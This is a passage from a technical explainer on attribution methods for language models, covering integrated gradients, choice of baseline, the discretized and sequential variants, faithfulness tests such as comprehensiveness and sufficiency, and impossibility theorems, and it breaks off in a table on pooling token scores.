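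Every path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. However, an average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is such an average, over paths that switch on one feature at a time. It matches integrated gradients on the toy review but not in general. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the numbers change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first number, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey add that the later uniqueness proofs also fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

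### Halfway to a word

An image can fade gradually to black, but tokens have no intermediate values, so integrated gradients interpolates between their embeddings. The vector halfway between the embeddings of padding and "good" belongs to no token. All the tokens' embeddings move together, so at $\alpha=0.5$ the model processes a whole sequence of such vectors. The gradients there may be a poor guide to how the model handles real text, much as LIME's scores can depend on how a model handles badly damaged sentences.

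Integrated gradients also gives each token far too many scores, one for every dimension of its embedding. In a worked example with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* adds up the 768 scores for each token, which preserves completeness and sign. The model labels one of the example's sentences, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative. Words like "dislike" get positive scores because they support the negative label, and words like "love" get negative scores.

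Other researchers instead take the L2 norm, or length, of the vector of scores. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) does this with a zero baseline. Suppose a token has just two dimensions, with scores of $+3$ and $-4$. Their sum is $-1$, the token's share of the change in the target score. Their L2 norm is 5, which measures the size of the effects without letting opposite signs cancel. A norm is never negative, and the tokens' norms generally don't add up to the change in the target score.

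Such choices can reverse a reader's conclusion. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the norm of the gradient, the lowest from gradient × input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who wanted to know whether the classifier reacts to people's names could not tell from these scores.

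*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) deliberately drops the sign. It sums each token's scores over the dimensions and then takes the absolute value, on the grounds that a mistaken step in a chain of reasoning may have a negative score and still have helped the model find the answer.

### Which baseline?

Every integrated-gradients score is relative to a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the input carries no signal and the target score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output. A baseline can meet the score condition and still carry signal. Suppose the embedding of a supposedly neutral token lies halfway towards "not", so that the toy path starts at $a=0.5$, $b=0$, $c=0$. The score there is still 0, but the attributions become $-1$ for "not", $-1$ for "good" and $+1$ for "kind". They still add up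 to $-1$, but the attribution for "good" has changed from 0 to the same negative value as "not".

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues chose a vector of zeros as the baseline. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector would represent a completely unimportant word, though they acknowledged that no real text produces it. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports an example in which integrated gradients highlighted no discernible pattern, and speculates that the zero baseline was mainly responsible.

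The padding token is a vocabulary entry used to fill short texts up to a common length. Enguehard (2023) objects in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that its embedding is untrained and so could happen to lie close to that of a meaningful word, as in the toy example. The drawback of the unknown token is that it stands for a word missing from the vocabulary, so the comparison is with an unfamiliar word rather than with no word.

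Enguehard recommends the mask token as the baseline. BERT learned to replace it with many different words, so ideally its embedding favours none of them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) supports this choice, reporting a model output of 0.05 for a sequence of 25 mask tokens, against 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. But for a single token the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask token was neutral only in longer sequences.

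The mask baseline also changes the meaning of the scores. They measure how *which* words are present affects the model's output, given that some words are present. With a zero baseline, the scores instead measure the change from an input the model never learned to process.

Seldon's example keeps the markers at the start and end of the text the same in the baseline as in the input. Because these markers don't change along the path, they score exactly zero. If they did change, part of the credit would go to markers that readers don't care about.

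Most generative models have no mask token to use as a baseline. Enguehard suggests padding for GPT-2, while *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses the average of all the tokens in the model's chain of reasoning. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar option, the mean of all input embeddings, in its tests on a RoBERTa model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs avoid the problem by using Steerling-8B, whose training included masked tokens. They argue that ordinary generative models never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

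### Discretized integrated gradients

One repair keeps the baseline and bends the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, route it close to the embeddings of real words, where the model's gradients should be more meaningful. They start at the input word and work back to the padding token:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in embedding space and pick one as an anchor.
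2. Check each dimension of the anchor. If its value lies between those of the input word and the baseline, keep it.
3. Otherwise, replace it with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the input word's own value. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the word has the value 1, the baseline has 0, and the path has 10 steps. An anchor value of 0.7 stays, but 1.3 becomes 0.9. The adjustment keeps every point between the word and the baseline in each dimension, which Sanyal and Ren require for their approximation of the integral. They have two rules for picking the anchor. The "greedy" rule takes the neighbour that moves least when adjusted, and the other takes the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. Since the steps now differ in length, the method multiplies each gradient by the distance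 to the next point:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl(x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k\bigr).$$

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews and report that their method beat ordinary integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of short review sentences, the greedy rule reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of words, rose from 0.248 to 0.310. People who ranked highlighted sentences by how well they justified the prediction also preferred the new method, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

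It is less clear that closeness to real words explains the gain. Across the nine combinations, the distance to real words correlated only weakly with performance (0.32 on average). On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90% of the best search rule's improvement, as measured by the change in log-probability after masking the top words.

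The bent path also makes it harder to improve the sum's accuracy. Adding steps works for ordinary integrated gradients, but here it lengthens the path and makes the sum less accurate. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, with slightly worse results on the log-probability test.

### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard's repair deals with the other oddity of the path, that all the words change at once. Sequential integrated gradients holds the rest of the sentence fixed and moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding. Let $\bar{x}^i$ be the sentence with word $i$ masked. The score for dimension $j$ of that word is

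$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=(x_{ij}-\bar{x}^i_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{x}^i+\alpha(x-\bar{x}^i)\bigr)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha.$$

The method adds up the dimensions for each word and then divides all the words' scores by a common norm.

Enguehard used the same three models and three datasets as Sanyal and Ren, and ran every method with both baselines. The comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better, were:

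| Dataset | Baseline | Ordinary | Discretized | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| SST-2 | mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | padding | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 |
| IMDB | mask | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | padding | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | mask | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

Changing the baseline from the padding token to the mask token improved ordinary integrated gradients more than replacing the straight path with a curved one did. With the mask baseline, the ordinary method beat the discretized method on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement Sanyal and Ren reported for the discretized method may therefore have depended on an unsuitable baseline. Aghababaei and colleagues left the discretized method out of their own comparison because it requires heavy computation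 and its gains on RoBERTa were inconsistent.

The sequential method beat the ordinary one in seven of the nine combinations with the mask baseline. Enguehard concludes that intermediate sentences should stay close in meaning to the original. But the mathematics suggests a simpler explanation. As Enguehard notes, completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^i).$$

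The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score, with the mask token as the replacement. Dividing by a common norm does not change the order of the words, so sequential integrated gradients ranks words as leave-one-out does, apart from numerical error. The scores from either method need not add up to the change in the target score. For a 25-word sentence, leave-one-out produces this ranking with 26 forward passes, while sequential integrated gradients needs 250 gradient calculations even at ten steps per word. Enguehard did not include leave-one-out in the comparison. The good results are therefore evidence for masking one word at a time, at least on a test that also removes words, but not for integrating gradients.

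Computing integrated gradients for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days on one graphics card, or more than three and a half minutes per review.

### Large generative models

Each step of integrated gradients needs its own forward and backward pass. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass on a workstation graphics card. At that speed, a single gradient takes about a tenth of a second, and 20 steps of integrated gradients take about two seconds. Computing a separate attribution for each of 500 generated tokens would take roughly 50 seconds with single gradients and 16 minutes with integrated gradients, if the passes ran one after another.

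Much of the work from 2026 therefore uses methods that need only one backward pass. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* uses the plain gradient to measure how much one reasoning step influences another. The paper also tested gradient × input and five-step integrated gradients, and all three methods gave similar results. Integrated gradients was marginally better but required substantially more computation.

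Liu and colleagues also start from the gradient, and use its norm to score each token. The norm measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding could have. One version of their method explains the logit of a chosen next token. Another, called Fisher Scope, identifies the tokens that most affect the model's whole distribution over next tokens, which is useful in translation, where several continuations may be equally good. Neither version can show whether a token raised or lowered the model's score.

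Evidence is mixed on whether integrated gradients is worth the extra computation its steps require. Liu and colleagues compared 20-step integrated gradients with gradient × input on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using two datasets. They replaced the top-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Integrated gradients did worse in six of the twelve comparisons, clearly better in one, and about the same in five. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also replaced tokens with zeros, but found that integrated gradients beat gradient × input on all three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including by 61.6 to 29.2 on a combined score for reading-comprehension questions.

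Jantsch and colleagues' own method scored higher still and takes one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the output direction that raises the target token's logit and carries it back through the network, treating the attention weights and other non-linear parts as approximately linear. It does not satisfy completeness, but it comes closer than the low-compute alternatives. Their measure of the gap between the summed scores and the target logit averaged 0.73 for this method, 1.01 for gradient × input and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

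LRP is also in use again, in a version adapted to attention called AttnLRP. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score the tokens of long prompts, citing its speed and its sparse, faithful explanations. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes LRP as a modified gradient × input in a single backward pass, and uses it to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. Tracing how relevance flows between layers takes many more backward calculations, which the software runs in batches. LRP lacks implementation invariance, but this does not seem to concern its users much.

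Researchers still use integrated gradients where a suitable baseline exists or the amount of computation is acceptable. Madsen and colleagues apply it to Steerling-8B with the mask token as the baseline, and *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies it to chains of reasoning with a padding baseline.

Long answers cause difficulties for all of these methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate when a method computes gradients over many generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that scoring the answer directly against the prompt misses influence that passes through intermediate generated text. For example, a model might multiply two numbers from the prompt, write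 down the product, and later use it in the final answer. They instead score every generated token against the prompt and all earlier generated tokens, then combine the influence along each route from the prompt to the answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

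## Faithfulness: whether the scores reflect the model

The comparisons of integrated-gradients methods above relied on comprehensiveness, one of several tests meant to show whether attributions are faithful. These tests also have problems, some of which they share with the attribution methods.

### Faithful or plausible

An attribution is plausible if it matches what people think should matter. In the LIME paper's newsgroup example, a classifier used the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism. Highlighting "Posting" is faithful but implausible, because the word has nothing to do with atheism. Highlighting "God" and "belief" in the same post would be plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the classifier gave the same answer without those words. It would also be more harmful, because it would hide the classifier's reliance on "Posting".

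Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether scores that match human highlights are also faithful to the model. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that justify each label. For three generative models, they measured how closely the top-scoring 20% of tokens matched the human marks and how well those tokens preserved the model's prediction. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.02 to +0.03. The samples of 351 to 493 texts were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 about 80% of the time, so a weaker link is possible. Still, a close match with human highlights, such as LIME-LLM achieved, is poor evidence of faithfulness.

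### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard removal tests come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ top-scoring tokens of a text $x$, and $f$ the target score. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, give the definitions as

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T_k).$$

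A high comprehensiveness means that the model needed the highlighted words. A low sufficiency means that those words are nearly enough on their own.

The toy review "Not good. Kind staff." shows that the two tests can disagree. Its score for negative sentiment is $-2b+4ab-c$, which equals 1 for the full text. Compare an explanation that highlights "not" and "good" with one that highlights "not" and "staff", a word the formula ignores:

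| Highlighted words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| "not", "staff" | −3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness favours the explanation with the irrelevant word. Once "not" is gone, "good" makes the review positive, so removing "not" and "good" lowers the negative score by less than removing "not" alone. Sufficiency favours the better explanation, because "Not good" is even more negative than the full review. Each test measures the effect of one removal, and other removals can give different results when words interact.

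### What the removal does to the text

Both tests remove tokens from the model's input, so they cause the same kind of distribution shift as LIME. Sufficiency removes the most, typically keeping only a fifth of the tokens.

Basu and Chakraborty deal with this by comparing the highlighted words with random sets of the same size. They measure how much of the prediction a set of words $r$ preserves:

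$$\mathrm{NSR}(r)=\frac{s(x^r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ its score when only the words in $r$ remain, and $s(\varnothing)$ its score for an empty text. In one of their examples, the model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and an empty text 0.50. Attention weights, which set how much information the model passes from one token to another, pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words alone score 0.72, so they preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28, or 79%. They beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

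If words from other reviews fill the gaps, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test on seven generative models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using attention weights and gradients as the explanations. When they deleted the other words, the explanation did worse than random in 18 of the 56 combinations, 14 of which used gradients. Filling the gaps instead reversed some verdicts. For attention on Llama 3.2, the win rate fell from 86% to 43% on e-SNLI but rose from 71% to 92% on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer. For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, the win rate stayed at 77%, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a high win rate under only one kind of removal. For GPT-2 on short reviews, replacing words with padding or unknown tokens instead of deleting them cut the win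 rate from 60% to 13%.

The wording of the prompt also matters. On e-SNLI, rephrasing the instruction to GPT-2 raised the gradient's win rate from 15% to 69%. However, GPT-2 chose the correct label out of three only about a third of the time on that dataset, roughly what random guessing would achieve, so there may have been little in its predictions to explain.

Raw comprehensiveness scores hide these problems. Basu and Chakraborty applied the same ideas to steps in chains of reasoning, and tested both whether the raw score passed a threshold and whether the explanation beat random removals. The two tests disagreed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the raw score passed the threshold although the explanation did not clearly beat random choices, because removing almost anything harmed the output.

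Removal tests may also favour attribution methods that work by removal. If a test removes one word, no method can beat leave-one-out, provided that it removes the word in the same way, because it has already measured the quantity being tested. Huang and Chan argue in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that Value Zeroing, which sets each token's internal representation to zero in turn, should in theory be unbeatable on deletion tests that measure changes in probability. This is too strong for tests that remove several words. In the toy review, leave-one-out ranks "not" and "good" highest and so gets the lower comprehensiveness of 2. But the advantage did appear when Huang and Chan removed tokens from three classification datasets in steps of 5% and recorded how often the answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed. Value Zeroing had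 the highest average, 0.286, against 0.265 for gradient × input, 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores.

### Randomization tests

Another way to check faithfulness is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar and colleagues (2021) ran two such tests on four datasets, using classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both.

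For one test, they trained each classifier twice, starting the layers on top of the pretrained network from different random values. The two versions gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and Zafar and colleagues compared their explanations only on those texts. For the other test, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. They measured the overlap between the top-scoring 25% of tokens, $A$ and $B$, as

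$$J=100\times\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical sets score 100, while two random selections would score about 14. The averages over the 16 combinations of network and dataset were:

| Method | Two random starts | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the input) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

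An overlap of 56 means the two explanations share roughly 72% of their top tokens. The twin classifiers would therefore show their users noticeably different highlights.

Zafar and colleagues go too far in treating this as a failure of the explanations on the grounds that the twins are functionally equivalent. Implementation invariance, the axiom behind their test, applies only to networks whose outputs match on every input. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all labels and still respond differently when someone deletes a word, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ.

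The comparison with the untrained copy is more worrying, because resetting the top layers changed the plain gradient's highlights no more than retraining did. The highlights are therefore weak evidence of what those layers learned. However, the pretrained network underneath kept its weights, and much of the model's sensitivity to particular words may come from there. Zafar and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which stays the same if a word's effect only changes sign. Kernel SHAP did much better on this test, with an overlap of 29 with the untrained copy, against 65 between the two trained versions.

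They also replaced tokens with an "unknown" token, in order of score, until the label changed. For a trained BERT classifier on IMDB reviews, this took 10% of the tokens with Kernel SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with the gradient and 58% in random order. This ranking is now mainly of historical interest, because the classifiers were small and the test resembles Kernel SHAP's own procedure. The more lasting finding is that every method also beat random order on the untrained copies. An untrained network still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should identify them. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that the highlighted words reflect anything the model learned from its training examples.

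### Correlated words and conflicting methods

Some instability in word rankings between training runs is unavoidable if the rankings are faithful. Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together in the training texts. A classifier can rely on either word, so two training runs may produce equally accurate classifiers that rely on different ones. A faithful ranking then puts "Los" first for one classifier and "Angeles" first for the other.

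Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem and checked the proof by computer. When features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking allows no ties, not that the scores add up. The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance to a model rather than its score in one text. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging importance scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. That many runs is feasible for fine-tuning BERT but not for pretraining a large language model. The average also describes the whole group of models, while someone who has to explain a decision needs to know about the model that made it.

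Two methods can also disagree about the same model. As Sarpong and Commey argue, this often happens because they rest on different assumptions, so a disagreement does not by itself show that either method is wrong.

A test can still show that a method does not answer the user's question. For a short review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient of Llama 3.1-8B gave its top score to "a". Basu and Chakraborty found that the words selected by the gradient did worse than every random set, whether they deleted the remaining words or replaced them. A tiny change to the embedding of "a" may have a large effect, but that does not tell a reader which words supported the label.

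### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a model's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that several popular methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions. The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete in the earlier sense that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over several baselines).
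2. The method is linear in the following sense. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside that neighbourhood.
4. The possible models include ones that behave in any way of interest near the current value and follow simple, piecewise linear functions elsewhere.

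Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises, and neural networks of moderate size satisfy the fourth.

Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at 1, whether the output climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and is still rising at the current value, or climbs to 1.2 first and is falling by then. The second premise extends this to models with many features, because in a sum of separate functions each feature can be treated on its own.

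Now let the user apply any rule that takes the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the other is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

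$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee anything better. In particular, increasing a feature with a positive score may not increase the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

A method could fail in the worst case over all models and still work well on most real ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of one-feature models with randomly drawn coefficients. For a suitable baseline, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost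 every experiment.

They did not test text. The third premise fails for Kernel SHAP when each word is either present or absent, but the same ambiguity still arises. The toy formula $2b-4ab+c$ has the same Shapley values as the simpler formula $-2a+c$, including 0 for "good", and both give the full review a score of $-1$. Deleting "good" raises the first formula's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. Integrated gradients also gives both formulas the same word scores, so a reader cannot tell from either explanation whether "good" matters.

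The theorem does not cover every case. All of these methods describe a linear model correctly. The plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. LIME is not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to it, but that does not guarantee that it works. In the experiments, LIME and gradients sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

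The most dependable alternative is to change the input and observe how the model's output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that testing enough changed inputs will reveal whether a feature matters, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example with ten pixels, finding a small effect with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 model evaluations. Checking what the model would do without a single word, such as "good", only requires deleting the word and running the model once more.

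### Simpler models and grouped features

One reply to such results is that the methods are expected to explain too wide a range of models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what someone who already knows a model's prediction and general type learns from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone allows.

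If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative about its behavior at other inputs. Bending the function very close to that point can produce any gradient without changing the predictions on any finite set of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. SHAP is uninformative even for sums of single-feature functions if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. In that case it recovers each feature's contribution at the given input exactly, but those contributions don't constrain the model's predictions at other inputs.

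These positive results are modest, since an explanation counts as informative even if it only restricts the model's behaviour in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues also proved them only for tabular data. Applying them to a language model would require evidence that its output changes smoothly enough in the relevant region. Günther and colleagues suggest attaching such information about stability to explanations. They also accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in debugging, where a developer can follow up a hint with further tests. LIME's highlight on "Posting" was such a hint, and counting the word in the training posts confirmed the problem.

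*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. The toy review shows how grouping can help. If "not" and "good" are always present or absent together, with $g$ equal to 1 when they are present, the formula becomes $-2g+c$. This no longer has an interaction, so all the measures of contribution agree on $-2$ for "not good".

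### Comparisons on generative models in 2026

Researchers have tried to make removal tests gentler. In soft deletion, a token's attribution determines the probability of removing it, so the test uses all the scores instead of only the top few. Suppose the scores $s_i$ lie between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness version keeps it with probability $1-s_i$. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the resulting changes in the model's probabilities for the next token, and $\Delta_0$ the change when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

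$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests simply by giving high scores. If every token gets 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps 90% of the text, so the output barely changes, and the comprehensiveness test removes 90%, so the output changes a lot. But identical scores don't show which tokens matter. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and reached 0.089.

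Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average is $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. Raising each to the power of one half gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

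With this control, random scores fall to last place on sufficiency for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over five datasets. No method clearly leads. On comprehensiveness, the picture is less reassuring, as the averages for the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show:

| Method | Controlled sufficiency | Controlled comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (last layer) | 0.619 | 0.416 |
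| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

On comprehensiveness, Value Zeroing was level with random scores, and integrated gradients and gradient × input did slightly worse. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. It came first on comprehensiveness for all three models, but they chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using its results on these same measures, so part of its lead may come from tuning. In the tests on the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words badly. Zeroed embeddings are also still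 unlike normal text.

Jantsch and colleagues found that the difficulty of a test depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. When they masked input tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every method they compared with theirs did much worse on IMDB reviews, where many words convey the sentiment.

The methods still differ in computing time. Huang and Chan measured 0.6 seconds per IMDB review on Llama-3.1-8B for gradient × input, 6.5 for integrated gradients with 16 steps, and 45 for Value Zeroing. ReAGent, which replaces tokens with alternatives from a smaller language model, took 17.5 seconds in a reduced setting. It ranked second to last on controlled sufficiency for both of the smaller models they tested.

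LIME is missing from these comparisons. Shilpika and colleagues did include it, along with occlusion (which masks one token or span at a time), two gradient methods and ReAGent. They used six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking. They report that their own method was better than the others or close to them in most cases. It compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with the probability when one token $p_\mu$ is unknown:

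$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(\text{response}\mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response}\mid \text{prompt without the value of } p_\mu)}.$$

The method calculates the denominator by averaging over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This avoids unnatural gaps but takes a lot of computation. The method also gives easily guessed tokens scores close to zero, a weakness that Pham and colleagues found in input marginalization.

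Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME only on BERT, and its results depended heavily on text length. LIME's top words preserved more of the prediction than those of integrated gradients, attention or the gradient on short reviews, but on the longer IMDB reviews LIME came third, well behind the gradient and attention. This may be because a fixed number of random deletions covers a long text less well than a short one.

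## Pooling token scores into word and sentence scores

The faithfulness tests above mostly judged scores for single tokens. People think about a hotel review in words and sentences, so software usually combines the token scores before displaying them. This step is called relevance pooling, though most papers call it aggregation. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining text generation, describes it as fundamental but often overlooked. The choice of pooling rule can change which sentence looks most important even when the token scores stay the same.

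### From word pieces to sentences

Sarti and colleagues give the example of the word "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into "Expl" and "anation". Gradient methods first score every embedding dimension of each piece. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) already used the term "pooling" for merging scores across these dimensions. Pooling the scores of the two pieces then gives a score for the word. In the toy review "Not good. Kind staff.", pooling the scores of "not" and "good" gives a score for the phrase "not good", which is also the whole first sentence.

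Word scores are usually sums. Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, trained BERT to predict whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. They scored each word $w$ by adding up gradient × input over its pieces:

$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_{t\in w}\nabla_{e(t)}f\cdot e(t),$$

where $e(t)$ is the embedding of piece $t$. They also ranked words by the magnitude of gradient × input, ignoring its sign. These rankings came closer to the words that professional editors had corrected or deleted, which is evidence of plausibility only. Sarti and colleagues took a shortcut in a study of Turkish job titles. When a title had several tokens, they used the score of the first one, which leaves out whatever the model took from the rest.

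Pooling pieces into words before pooling the words into a sentence can change the sentence score if the software takes means, but not if it takes sums. Suppose a sentence has one word of three pieces, each scoring $+1$, and another word of a single piece scoring $-1$. The mean over the four pieces is 0.5, but the mean of the two word means is 0. The order also matters for absolute values. Two pieces of one word scoring $+3$ and $-2$ contribute 5 if the software takes absolute values before adding, but 1 if it adds the pieces first.

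### Five rules

Let $S$ be the set of tokens in a sentence, $n$ their number and $\phi_i$ the score of token $i$. The table applies five rules to the toy review, whose Shapley values and integrated gradients are both $-2$ for "not", $0$ for "good" and $+1$ for "kind". The table leaves out "staff" for now, because the model's formula does not use that word. The third column uses an example from the Inseq documentation.

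| Rule | Formula | Scores 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 | "Not good." | "Kind staff." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ | −0.3 | −2 | +1 |
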